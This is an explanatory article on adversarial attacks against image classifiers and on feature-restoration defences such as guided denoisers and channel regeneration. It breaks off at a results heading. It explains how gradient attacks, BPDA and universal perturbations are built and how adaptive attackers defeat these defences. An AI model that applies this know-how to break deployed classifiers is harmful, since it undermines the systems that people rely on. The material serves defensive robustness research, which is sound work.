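# Feature restoration in deep networks as a defence against adversarial perturbations, and the role of convex hulls

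## How adversarial changes spread through a network, and what it means to restore a feature

A deep neural network that classifies images works in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by learned weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. The numbers a hidden layer produces for an image are called features. Early features respond to edges and textures, and later ones respond to whatever separates one class from another. The network's prediction is the class with the highest score.

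In 2013 and 2014, Battista Biggio, Christian Szegedy and their respective colleagues showed that someone who knows an image-classifying network can change an image so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the network confidently gives the wrong class. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Feature restoration is one kind of defence. It adds a module inside the network, called a restorer, that tries to turn the damaged features back into features that lead to the right class. Some restorers use convex combinations (weighted averages of known features) or a convex hull (the region that all such averages fill) to guide or limit the repair.

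### Attacks and their budgets

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, give the usual definition of an adversarial example. If a network assigns a natural image x to class l, an image x′ is adversarial if it is close to x but the network assigns it to a different class. The attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong class and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

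Most work on restoration measures how close an adversarial image is to the original by the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The attacker's perturbation budget ε caps this distance. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8 lets the attacker shift every value by up to about 3% of the range. In *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) attacked VGG-16, a standard network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy fell from 91.1% on clean images to 20.6% at ε = 2 and 0.1% at ε = 8.

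The simplest attack is the Fast Gradient Sign Method, or FGSM. The attacker computes the gradient of the network's loss J with respect to the pixels, which shows for each pixel whether raising or lowering it makes the network more wrong, and then moves every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

One gradient computation is enough, so FGSM is cheap, and it is also fairly weak. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM, or iterative FGSM) repeats the step several times with smaller moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is almost the same loop: it usually starts from a random point within the budget, and after each step it pulls the image back inside the budget if it has strayed out. *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training* (2018) uses PGD to measure damage to features because FGSM does not find adversarial examples reliably, least of all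 in networks that have already trained on FGSM examples. (A trap for anyone reading the original papers: Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, use the letters PGD for a "pixel guided denoiser", which is a defence.)

The C&W attack, which takes its name from Carlini and Wagner, has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest change that works, by minimising

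‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

where ℓ falls as the score of the target class rises above the score of its nearest rival. A search over the constant c balances the two terms: too small, and the image barely changes and keeps its label; too large, and the change becomes visible. A further setting, κ, determines how far the target class must lead, so the attacker can ask for a narrow win or a confident one.

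AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020, is a fixed set of four attacks. Three use gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random using only the network's outputs. A defence fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. Because the settings are fixed, researchers can compare defences on the same test.

### What the attacker knows

The strength of the attack algorithm is only half the story. The other half is which network the attacker ran it on.

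In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on another model and uses them against the target. This often works, and Carlini and Wagner note that two models can share adversarial examples even when they were built with different methods and trained on entirely different data. In an oblivious attack, the attacker has the target classifier and its weights but computes the attack as though there were no defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker has the whole defended system, including the restorer, and optimises against all of it at once.

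Carlini and Wagner call the oblivious attacker "zero-knowledge" and the adaptive one "perfect-knowledge". Their "limited-knowledge" attacker knows the type of defence and how it was trained, but not its parameters. This attacker trains a copy of the defended system, attacks the copy, and uses the resulting adversarial examples against the original. So an attacker who uses a transfer attack may know nothing about the defence or may know it well.

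Defences can perform far worse against adaptive attacks than against oblivious ones. One of the ten defences that Carlini and Wagner examined was a second network, by Gong and colleagues, that flags adversarial images of handwritten digits. It was 98% accurate against an oblivious C&W attack. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and the detector into a single function and ran the same attack on it. The attack succeeded every time, with only about 10% more distortion. Adaptive attacks also defeated the other nine defences.

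Newer work shows the same pattern, though less severely. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) built a detector that separates clean CIFAR-10 images from AutoAttack images almost perfectly when the attack ignores the detector. Its area under the ROC curve, the standard measure of detection, was 99.99 out of 100. They then wrote an attack that fools the classifier while also lowering the detector's score. With the detector set to raise false alarms on 5% of clean images, the system withstood that attack on only 21% to 23% of the images it had classified correctly beforehand. The two figures measure different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the loss in performance, but the first gave little indication of the second.

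Both of these defences detect attacks rather than repair features. But a restorer is vulnerable in the same way, because it is also a differentiable function that an informed attacker can include in the optimisation.

Papers in this literature obscure the distinction by using "white-box" for both oblivious and adaptive attacks. Liao and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker computed it on the target model or on a group of models that includes the target, and they concede in a footnote that Carlini and Wagner call such attacks oblivious. *Enhanced Countering Adversarial Attacks via Input Denoising and Feature Restoring* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same definition but does not include such a footnote. Carlini and Wagner use "white-box" for an attacker who knows everything. A white-box accuracy figure therefore means very little unless the reader checks whether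 the attacker's gradients passed through the defence.

### How a small change grows on its way through

The network can be split into two parts. The encoder, which contains most of the layers, turns an image x into a final feature vector h, called the embedding. The head, the short last part, turns h into a class. The attacker can alter only x, and the head receives only h, so the damage depends on how the encoder changes h in response to a small change in x.

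Liao and colleagues measured this directly. For a layer l, write f_l(x) for its features on the clean image and f_l(x_p) for its features on a perturbed version. Their relative distortion is

E_l = ‖f_l(x_p) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

with ‖·‖ as the sum of absolute values. A value of 0.1 means that the features have moved by a tenth of their own size. They computed it through Inception v3, a network for the ImageNet photographs, on 30 adversarial images. The attack was a four-step iterative FGSM against three networks at once, with ε = 16.

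The paper plots the relative distortion at each layer as a set of curves. For adversarial images the distortion climbs from layer to layer and ends high, while for images with Gaussian random noise it ends far lower. The paper's text does not state how strong the Gaussian noise was, so the two kinds of change may not have been equal in size, and 30 images is a small sample.

Liao and colleagues looked for this effect after a denoiser they had trained to clean adversarial images pixel by pixel failed to restore accuracy. That failure is perhaps better evidence of the effect than the curves. On images attacked at ε = 16, the denoiser cut the average distance from the clean image by more than 60%, from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. The third curve shows why. The little noise that remained after cleaning grew through the layers until, at the top, it was close to the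 distortion from an untouched adversarial image.

Zhang and colleagues supply the layer-by-layer numbers. They used a similar ratio, averaged over the channels of each layer, on VGG-16 under a ten-step PGD attack. They also measured a second copy of the network after adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples as well as clean ones. These are the values for the last four convolutional layers:

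| Layer | Standard, ε = 2 | Standard, ε = 8 | Adversarially trained, ε = 2 | Adversarially trained, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv10 | 0.72 | 1.18 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| conv11 | 0.91 | 1.42 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| conv12 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| conv13 | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.23 | 0.66 |

In the standard network at ε = 8, the adversarial change in the last layer is nearly twice the size of the clean features, so it makes up most of the resulting vector. Adversarial training keeps this ratio much lower, and the ratio falls in the last layer.

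Why does the change grow at all? *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) states the standard bound for networks with ReLU activations (the function that replaces negative numbers with zero). If δ_l is the change in the features at layer l and W_l is that layer's weight matrix, then

‖δ_l‖ ≤ σ_max(W_l) · ‖δ_(l−1)‖

Here σ_max, the largest singular value, is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. The change must shrink if σ_max is below 1, and may grow if it is above 1, though it need not, because σ_max gives only an upper bound. These factors multiply across layers, and *DeepDefense* (2025) draws the same conclusion from the product of the layers' gains. A gain of 1.5 per layer over ten layers makes a change about 58 times larger.

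The ceiling also suggests why random noise behaves differently. A layer that works on 1,000 numbers might triple any change along one direction and halve any change along the other 999. Random noise spreads over all the directions, so very little of it is tripled, and it comes out at about half its size. An attacker who follows the gradient can put the whole change along the one direction that triples it. Real layers are more complicated, but the evidence fits. *Regularizing deep networks using efficient layerwise adversarial training* (2017) compares random and gradient-based changes to hidden features in a two-dimensional plot of the penultimate layer. The classes stay clearly separated under random changes, even strong ones, but the network can no longer tell them apart under gradient-based changes.

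Random noise still does harm. Zhang and colleagues found that distortion from Gaussian noise peaked at the third layer of the standard network, dropped suddenly, and then rose steadily through the remaining layers. Accuracy under the heaviest Gaussian noise was poor, at 39.9%, but far above the 0.1% under PGD at ε = 8.

The growth is also more uneven across layers than an averaged curve suggests. Yun and colleagues measured how much the change grew from each layer to the next, correcting for the number of values in each layer, and compared attacks with harmless edits (random crops, horizontal flips and random noise). They used the harmless edits to set a ceiling on normal growth at each step. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, 87.51% of attacked images exceeded the ceiling at one or more steps, against 3.57% of harmlessly edited ones. On average, the largest step accounted for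 70.17% of the summed growth factors. They describe this as a tendency that depends on the setting, and some C&W and AutoAttack images stayed under the ceiling at every step. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forests* (2019) reports a compatible pattern for AlexNet and VGG-16 under C&W attacks, with slow growth in the first and last layers and faster growth in some of the middle ones.

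A restorer placed before the big jump has only small damage to repair, but it must remove nearly all of it because the jump will magnify whatever remains. The pixel denoiser failed because the errors it left were magnified in this way. A restorer placed after the jump can leave larger errors without causing failure, but the features it receives may already be badly wrong.

*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) shows feature maps of attacked images activating in regions with no relevant content. This noise is easy to see, but the paper warns that its level is hard to compare between models, particularly when their architecture or training differs. The same caution applies to all these ratios, so the rise down a single column of the table above is safer evidence than the gap between the standard and adversarially trained columns.

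### The restoration problem

Li and colleagues set out the problem in terms of the encoder and the head. Their system, IDFR, pairs an image denoiser with a feature restorer. Given an adversarial version x′ of a clean image x, the denoiser should produce an image x* as close to x as possible. Where denoising itself damages the image, the restorer should recover a feature that the head assigns to the class it would have given the clean embedding.

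Li and colleagues point out that the problem is under-determined, because different clean images can share the same adversarial counterpart. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If the budget ε is 8, each number in the clean image could be any of up to 17 values around the one in x′, which leaves about 10 to the power 3,780 candidates for the original. Nearly all of them are not plausible photographs, and the plausible ones mostly look alike, but x′ alone does not identify the original. Li and colleagues therefore relax the problem and state it in terms of the classifier's loss and ε.

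The relaxation makes the task easier, because the head does not need the original feature. It gives the right class to a whole region of features, and any point in that region will do. Borkar, Heide and Karam (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, make this explicit. They write two conditions for a restorer D acting on a layer's features Φ, where u is the clean input to the layer and r is the disturbance:

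D(Φ(u + r)) ≈ Φ(u)  and  D(Φ(u)) ≈ Φ(u)

The first condition requires the restorer to repair perturbed features. The second requires it to do no harm to clean features, so the designer doesn't need a separate detector to decide when to switch it on. Borkar and colleagues count the two sides of ≈ as similar if the network regains its classification accuracy, so a "restored" feature may be quite unlike the original.

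A restorer cannot recover information that is missing from the feature vector it receives. If an attacked cat image and an attacked dog image produce the same feature vector, the restorer gives both the same output, so it must get at least one wrong, however long it is trained. Exact collisions are surely rare, but near-collisions between classes cause a milder form of the same problem. A person can still recognise the cat in the attacked image, so the information survives in the pixels. It may not survive in the feature vector, which is a concern for any defence applied late in the network.

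A hidden layer is one of three places where a defender can intervene. A defender can also clean the image before it enters the network, as the denoiser of Liao and colleagues does. *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervision* (2021) does this at test time. It trains the network on a side task that needs no labels, on the assumption that an attack that spoils the features for classification also spoils them for the side task. It then adjusts the incoming image, within its own purification budget, until performance on the side task improves.

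The defender can instead change the network. Adversarial training is the main example. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, it raised VGG-16's accuracy at ε = 8 from 0.1% to 37.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.1% to 85.1%. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) targets the amplification directly by adding a training penalty to keep the network's Lipschitz constant low. This constant is the most the output can change per unit of change in the input.

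Borkar and colleagues repair hidden layers by training only the added modules, leaving every weight of the original network unchanged. This takes less computation than retraining the network, and it suits someone who already has a good classifier and does not want to change it. Repair and retraining can also be combined. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* adds denoising operations to the hidden layers and trains the whole network adversarially, which makes it harder to tell how much of the benefit comes from the repair.

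### Convex combinations, convex hulls and mixup

Many features would lead the head to the correct output, so a designer has to choose which ones to steer towards. The features of known images are an obvious place to start. A convex combination of points h₁, …, hₙ is a weighted average w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ with non-negative weights that sum to one. The convex hull of the points is the set of all their convex combinations.

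The convex hull of the points A = (0, 0), B = (4, 0) and C = (0, 4) is the triangle ABC, including its edges and interior. Every point in it is a weighted average of A, B and C. Weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give (1, 1), putting all the weight on B gives B itself, and splitting the weight equally between B and C gives (2, 2), the midpoint of the edge joining them. The point (3, 3) lies outside the hull because it would need weights of 0.75 on both B and C. The weights must sum to 1, so A would need a weight of −0.5, and negative weights are not allowed.

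The convex hull of two points is the line segment between them. Embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, so their hull can't be drawn, but the arithmetic is the same. Any average of points in the hull is also in the hull, a standard fact that Li and colleagues state as a theorem and prove by induction.

Mixup, which Hongyi Zhang and three co-authors published in 2018, trains a network on weighted averages of images instead of single images. It draws two training images at random, blends them pixel by pixel with a random weight, and blends their labels with the same weight. An image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". The network learns to shift its predictions gradually between examples, where they might otherwise change abruptly. Li and colleagues name mixup as an inspiration for their restorer, which trains on blends of embeddings instead of images.

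## A denoiser guided by hidden features, and its test by attackers who knew of it

After their pixel denoiser left accuracy stuck at about 14%, Liao and colleagues kept the denoising network but changed its training loss. They called the result the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD). It beat 106 other defences in a 2017 competition, but by April 2018 two other groups had each reduced its accuracy to zero. HGD cleans the image, so it is an input denoiser rather than a restorer. However, its training target lies in the hidden layers, and the attack that broke it also works on restorers.

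### A loss measured in the hidden layers

The denoiser is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image in stages to combine information from distant pixels, then enlarges it again. Side connections carry fine detail from each shrinking stage to the matching enlarging stage. The network outputs an estimate of the adversarial noise, and subtracting this estimate from the attacked image x′ gives the cleaned image x̂.

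The first version learned to minimise the pixel loss

L = ‖x̂ − x‖

where x is the clean image and ‖·‖ is again the sum of absolute values. This loss charges the same for any two pixel errors of the same size, although one may grow with depth and the other die out. A comparison in the paper shows how poor a guide pixel distance can be. Liao and colleagues also trained a plain autoencoder, which has no side connections and so loses fine detail. On images attacked at ε = 4, its output lay twice as far from the originals as the attacked images themselves (0.036 against 0.018), while the U-Net's output lay closer (0.014). Yet Inception v3, the classifier they were defending, got 51.4% of the autoencoder's images right and only 20.0% of the U-Net's.

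The guided loss compares features instead:

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖

As before, f_l(x) stands for the features at layer l. Liao and colleagues counted layers from the end and tried two of them:

- Feature-guided: L = ‖f₋₂(x̂) − f₋₂(x)‖, where layer −2 is the last convolutional layer.
- Logit-guided: L = ‖f₋₁(x̂) − f₋₁(x)‖, where layer −1 holds the logits, the raw class scores before the network turns them into probabilities.

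Neither needs labels, because the clean image supplies the target. A class-label-guided version does use labels, with the ordinary classification loss.

The training data came from 30,000 ImageNet photographs, with seven attacked versions of each made by one-step and iterative FGSM at budgets from 1 to 16. The denoiser cleans an attacked image, and Inception v3 computes features for the denoised image and the original. Training backpropagates the gradient of the difference between these features through Inception v3 to the denoiser, but updates only the denoiser's weights.

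HGD's output images are noisier than its inputs. Liao and colleagues plotted the noise that each denoiser predicted against the noise the attacker had added, and fitted a line. The slope was below 1 for the pixel denoiser, which removes only part of the noise, and above 1 for the logit-guided one, which subtracts more than was added. They concluded that HGD partly removes the attack and partly adds a helpful perturbation of its own. Newer purifiers (modules that clean an input before classification) seem to behave similarly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that they weaken or redirect a perturbation far more often than they restore the original response.

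Designers still use losses of this kind. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026), a method for certifying the robustness of features, trains a small U-Net so that the features of a denoised image point in the same direction as those of the clean image. It also uses a pixel loss, and it trains the U-Net on images with random noise instead of adversarial perturbations.

### Accuracy against attackers who ignored the denoiser

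Liao and colleagues reported these accuracies for Inception v3 on ImageNet, in per cent. In the oblivious columns, the attacker used Inception v3 alone or with two other networks. In the transfer columns, the attacker used Inception v4, which was not used in training.

| Defence | Clean | Oblivious, ε = 4 | Oblivious, ε = 16 | Transfer, ε = 4 | Transfer, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 61.2 | 41.0 |
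| Pixel-guided denoiser | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 67.5 | 55.7 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9 | 69.8 | 58.0 | 72.4 | 62.0 |
| Feature-guided denoiser | 76.1 | 73.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 71.8 |
| Logit-guided denoiser | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 72.2 |
| Class-label-guided denoiser | 74.9 | 75.8 | 73.2 | 74.5 | 71.1 |

Changing the loss raised accuracy at ε = 16 from 13.8% to 69.2%. Accuracy on clean images was half a point lower than with no defence. The denoiser also worked with a network and classes not used in its training. When trained with Inception v3 as its guide, it raised the accuracy of a ResNet from 38.4% to 71.7% at ε = 16, close to the 72.9% reached with a denoiser guided by the ResNet itself. Another run left 250 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes out of training, and accuracy on those classes still rose from 15.3% to 65.7%. The oblivious columns call for some caution because the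 test attacks followed recipes already used to make the training images.

The competition, which Google Brain organised for the NIPS 2017 conference, was a harder test because other people wrote the attacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. Teams submitted 91 untargeted and 65 targeted attack programs, which had to fool classifiers they could neither inspect nor query. The perturbation budget was 4, 8, 12 or 16, chosen at random for each batch of 100 images. The entry from Liao's team came first of 107, with 95.3% accuracy averaged over all the attacks that ran properly. It averaged the logits of four networks, each behind its own feature-guided denoiser. Two of the four networks had already gone through ensemble adversarial training, so the result can't be attributed to the denoisers alone.

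The average also hides large differences between attacks. After the contest, the organisers checked each defence's accuracy against the single attack that hurt it most. The winning denoiser's accuracy on this measure was 11.8%, while the highest, 53.6%, belonged to the entry in 24th place. The author of the attack that hurt the winner most had no access to the denoiser.

### The denoiser as the first layers of a longer network

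In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) gave the attacker the classifier, the denoiser and the weights of both, which Liao and colleagues had published. They ran ordinary PGD on ImageNet images through the two networks together, with a budget of 4, the smaller of the two in the table above. Accuracy fell to 0%. When they targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, the attack succeeded every time.

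They needed no new technique, and the reason is simple. Write D for the denoiser, f for the classifier and J for the loss. The deployed system computes f(D(x)), which is just a longer network whose first layers happen to be called a denoiser. The chain rule gives its gradient:

∇ₓ J(f(D(x)), y) = (∂D/∂x)ᵀ · ∇_z J(f(z), y), evaluated at z = D(x)

The right-hand factor shows which changes to the cleaned image would harm the classifier's performance. The left-hand factor translates them into changes to the raw image that produce those harmful changes after denoising. An oblivious attacker leaves out the left-hand factor and computes the right-hand one at the raw image instead of the cleaned one, which helps explain why the resulting perturbation often fails. The missing factor is easy to compute, because training HGD already involves propagating gradients back through the classifier and into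 the denoiser's layers, and the attacker only has to continue the same computation to the pixels.

To withstand this, the denoiser would have had to learn to turn every image within the budget into one that the classifier gets right. An image for Inception v3 has about 268,000 pixel values, but training covered only seven attacked versions of each photograph, all made without the denoiser in place. The loss penalised failures only on the training images. Because the weights are fixed, attackers can also search for as long as they like and use any failure they find.

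The same argument applies to a restorer between the encoder and the head, and to a system like IDFR that has both a denoiser and a restorer.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, had independently reached the same result at a smaller budget of 2. HGD kept 75% accuracy when they attacked only the classifier and 0% when they attacked the denoiser and classifier together. They call the gap between a model's measured and real robustness "obscurity", and here it was 75 percentage points. Adversarial training held up much better in their tests. A CIFAR-10 network trained that way had 47% accuracy under a gradient attack at ε = 8, and a second, gradient-free attack found extra failures on only 0.2% of images.

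Work on speech also suggests that the weakness lies in the combination of purifier and model. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes attacks on a purifier and a speaker-verification system together. For the purifier that held up best, the adversarial recordings that targeted the combined system failed against the verification system on its own, because they exploited a path through the purifier.

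A defender might try to block the gradient with a cleaning step that has no useful derivative, such as JPEG compression. Attackers can get around this with BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which runs the real step forwards but substitutes a simple approximation when computing gradients, often by treating the step as if it returned its input unchanged. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested this on 60 web-shop pages shown to AI agents. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against attackers who did not know of the defence and 8.3% against those who did. Evaluators of purifiers now often insist on testing against attackers who know of the defence, and *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) argues that good results from a test that leaves out the cleaning process may reflect an incomplete threat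 model instead of real strength.

### What remains if the attacker does not know

The paper by Liao and colleagues already contained a reply to Athalye and Carlini's attack. Besides the footnote about oblivious attacks, it argues that attackers rarely have full access in practice, so defending against those without it matters more. On this view, Athalye and Carlini showed that the defence fails against attackers with full access, which the paper had not claimed it could withstand.

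Athalye and Carlini did not accept this. They wrote that Carlini and Wagner had defined the oblivious attacker only as an extremely weak case, to show that some defences fail even against it. Many earlier schemes had passed that test. A serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place, and even in the usual black-box setting the attacker may know which defence is used and lack only its parameters.

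Secrecy is a weak basis for a defence, but HGD does have some value against attackers who don't know about it. Uesato and colleagues, who reduced HGD's accuracy to zero, still count it as progress against black-box attacks, and Kurakin and colleagues say that denoising can work in practice when the attacker is unaware of it. HGD should stop most adversarial images made for another model, or for the same model without a denoiser. It doesn't protect against anyone who downloads the published weights, and the 11.8% from the competition means that it doesn't reliably protect against skilled outsiders either.

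Later accounts often omit this distinction. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats the claim that HGD makes its target model more robust to both white-box and black-box attacks, which is true only if "white-box" means what Liao and colleagues meant by it.

### A denoiser trained on class activation features

Three years later, Zhou, Wang and colleagues, in *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space*, revised both the loss and the training attacks. They started from the idea that some channels of the last convolutional layer matter more than others for a given class. If f^k is the feature map of channel k and w^k is the weight that the output layer gives that channel for the predicted class, the class activation features are the products

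Φ(x) = [f¹w¹, f²w², …, f^K w^K]

A modest change in a channel that is decisive for the class affects Φ much more than a large change in a channel that barely counts towards it.

Training alternates between two steps. First, an attack changes the image within the budget to push Φ as far as possible from its clean value, using neither a label nor a standard attack recipe. Then the denoiser, a U-Net of the same design as HGD's, learns to bring Φ back towards that value by minimising ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x̂)‖, this time with the ordinary Euclidean distance. A variant compares the feature maps and the class weights separately. A second network, trained to distinguish cleaned images from real ones, adds a further loss that helps to keep fine texture.

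Against attacks on the bare classifier, a VGG-19, the gain over HGD was large. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, AutoAttack caused 11.8% errors with the new denoiser, called CAFD, and 45.7% with an HGD trained on C&W examples. But Zhou and colleagues also ran adaptive tests, to their credit. These are the error rates under PGD, with an HGD that they had retrained on PGD examples:

| What the attacker uses | Error with HGD | Error with CAFD |
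|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients through denoiser and classifier | 98.1% | 95.2% |
| BPDA, 20 steps | 85.0% | 51.3% |
| A similar denoiser that the attacker trained | 65.0% | 56.8% |

Under exact gradients, CAFD is about as broken as HGD, and the paper describes its protection as "destroyed". The BPDA row looks better, but there is little reason to rely on it because CAFD is differentiable, so an attacker who has it can use the exact gradient. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* offers a likely explanation for the gap, which is that an attack that treats a purifier as if it did nothing works well against mild filters and badly against purifiers that alter even clean images a lot.

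The last row is relevant to the argument about secrecy. Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker lacks the defender's weights, yet the defence still fails on more than half of the images.

In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, a follow-up from the same group, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that a denoiser can make a network less robust. They placed HGD in front of a CIFAR-10 network that had already been through adversarial training. The network alone kept 43.3% accuracy under PGD at ε = 8, but only 7.9% with HGD in front and the attack aimed at both. The denoiser was itself unprotected, so the attacker could exploit it. Attacked images lay 7.51 from the originals on average before preprocessing and 18.68 after it, which is consistent with this explanation.

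To remedy this, they generated the training attacks against the denoiser and classifier together, and kept regenerating them as the denoiser changed. This removed most of the harm, bringing accuracy under the same attack back to 41.7%, slightly below the network's accuracy without a denoiser.

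## Repairing feature channels damaged by universal perturbations

Attackers broke HGD and CAFD by computing a new perturbation for each image, using gradients passed through the denoiser. Borkar and colleagues defended against a more restricted attacker, who must choose one perturbation in advance and add it to every image. Their method, selective feature regeneration, inserts small repair modules into a trained network. It recovered most of the accuracy lost to this attacker on ImageNet, and a version with extra training also held up fairly well when the attacker knew about the defence.

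### One pattern for every image

A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern v that fools a network on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, set two conditions for it:

‖v‖_p ≤ ξ  and  P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

Here k(x) is the class the network assigns to a randomly drawn image x, ξ is the attacker's budget, and 1 − δ is the share of images whose class the attacker wants to change. The fooling rate is the share whose class actually changes.

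The algorithm starts with a perturbation v = 0 and goes through a set of training images, skipping any on which v already fools the network. For each of the others, it finds the smallest extra change that would push the image over the decision boundary, adds this change to v, and shrinks v to fit the budget if necessary. It makes several passes, until the fooling rate is high enough.

Universal perturbations computed from 10,000 training images, which changed each pixel value by at most 10 on the 0–255 scale, fooled six ImageNet networks on 78% to 94% of images not used to compute them. A perturbation made for VGG-19 also transferred to the other five networks, with a fooling rate above 53% on each. Once an attacker has such a perturbation, applying it takes one addition per image.

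A defender can't just store one pattern and subtract it, because there are many. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got a different pattern each time they shuffled the training images and reran the algorithm. The normalised inner product between any two of five such patterns was at most 0.1, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular.

### Ranking the channels

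Each filter in a convolutional layer slides over the layer's input and produces one feature map, or channel. Borkar and colleagues found that a universal perturbation disturbs some channels much more than others, and looked for a way to identify the most affected ones from the weights alone.

Let u be the clean input to a layer, r the disturbance in that input, and φ_m(u) the output of filter m, which has weights W_m. The change in the channel is e_m = φ_m(u + r) − φ_m(u), and it obeys

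‖e_m‖∞ ≤ ‖W_m‖₁ · ‖r‖_p

where ‖W_m‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the filter's weights. The proof is short. Each output value is a weighted sum of the inputs under the filter. If no input moves by more than ‖r‖∞, each term moves by at most its absolute weight times ‖r‖∞, and adding up the terms gives ‖W_m‖₁ · ‖r‖∞. The largest entry of a vector never exceeds its ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm, so the bound also holds for those.

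A filter with the weights 0.5, −0.5, 0.25 and −0.25 has an ℓ1 norm of 1.5. If an attacker can shift each input by 10, the output can shift by up to 15. This worst case occurs only if the perturbation raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one. In the first layers of CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, the largest changes that Borkar and colleagues observed closely followed the ranking of filters by ℓ1 norm.

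They then tested how much of the damage passes through the top-ranked channels. They added a universal perturbation to 1,000 training images, one per class, and removed its effect from the half of the first-layer channels with the largest norms. Accuracy rose from 10% to 56% in CaffeNet, from 25% to 68% in GoogLeNet and from 25% to 67% in VGG-16, all within two percentage points of accuracy on clean images. In VGG-16, the same operation on deeper layers recovered at least 84% of clean accuracy.

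This idealised test is the paper's evidence for repairing half of the channels. Removing exactly the added noise requires knowing the clean features, which a trained repair module has to estimate. Borkar and colleagues also expected that repairing more channels would improve accuracy, so 50% is a compromise between accuracy and overhead. The paper doesn't report results for repairing the bottom half or a random half, which would have been a better test of the ranking. The norm measures how much a channel's activations can change, but not how much the later layers depend on them, whereas CAFD weights its channels by their importance to the class.

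### The regeneration unit and its training

In each layer they treat, Borkar and colleagues send the top-ranked half of the channels through a regeneration unit. The other half passes unchanged. The unit has four convolutional layers in a row:

1. a 1×1 convolution, which mixes channels at each position
2. a 3×3 convolution, which also looks at neighbouring positions
3. a second 3×3 convolution
4. a final 1×1 convolution.

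A skip connection adds the unit's input to the output of these layers, so they only have to learn a correction. A correction close to zero leaves the features almost unchanged, which suits clean images, since they also pass through the unit.

The number of units equals the number of layers in the network, up to a maximum of six. To choose this limit, Borkar and colleagues tested networks with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units, placed at every second convolutional layer, starting from the first. Two units were enough for GoogLeNet. VGG-16 improved with up to six units and then became slightly worse, perhaps because the extra units overfitted.

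Training minimises the ordinary classification loss L over K images, some clean and some perturbed:

J(θ) = (1/K) · Σ L(y_k, Φ_reg(x_k))

where y_k is the correct label, Φ_reg is the network with its units in place and θ stands for the units' weights. The gradient flows back through the later layers of the original network, but only θ changes. Unlike HGD's feature-guided loss, this one needs labels and has no term that compares a repaired feature with the clean one.

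The training also needs plenty of different perturbations, or the units will learn to remove only a few particular patterns. These are expensive. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, needed more than 40 minutes to compute one with the original algorithm, and at that rate 2,000 would take about eight weeks. Borkar and colleagues computed 25 and made 2,000 synthetic ones by blending them. The blend starts at zero, and each step draws a stored pattern v_new and a random weight α between 0 and 1:

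v_syn(t) = α · v_new + (1 − α) · v_syn(t − 1)

The steps repeat until the ℓ2 norm (ordinary length) of the blend exceeds that of the shortest stored pattern.

Every synthetic pattern is a convex combination of stored patterns and the zero pattern, so it lies in their convex hull. It therefore stays within the budget, because an average of pixel changes between −10 and 10 is also between −10 and 10, but it may not fool the network. The length requirement excludes weak blends, but it probably also limits variety. For example, if two patterns have equal length and a normalised inner product of 0.1, a blend that must reach 95% of that length needs at least 94% of the weight on one of them. Unless the 25 stored patterns differ a lot in length, most of the 2,000 synthetic patterns are probably close to one of them.

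### Results on ImageNet

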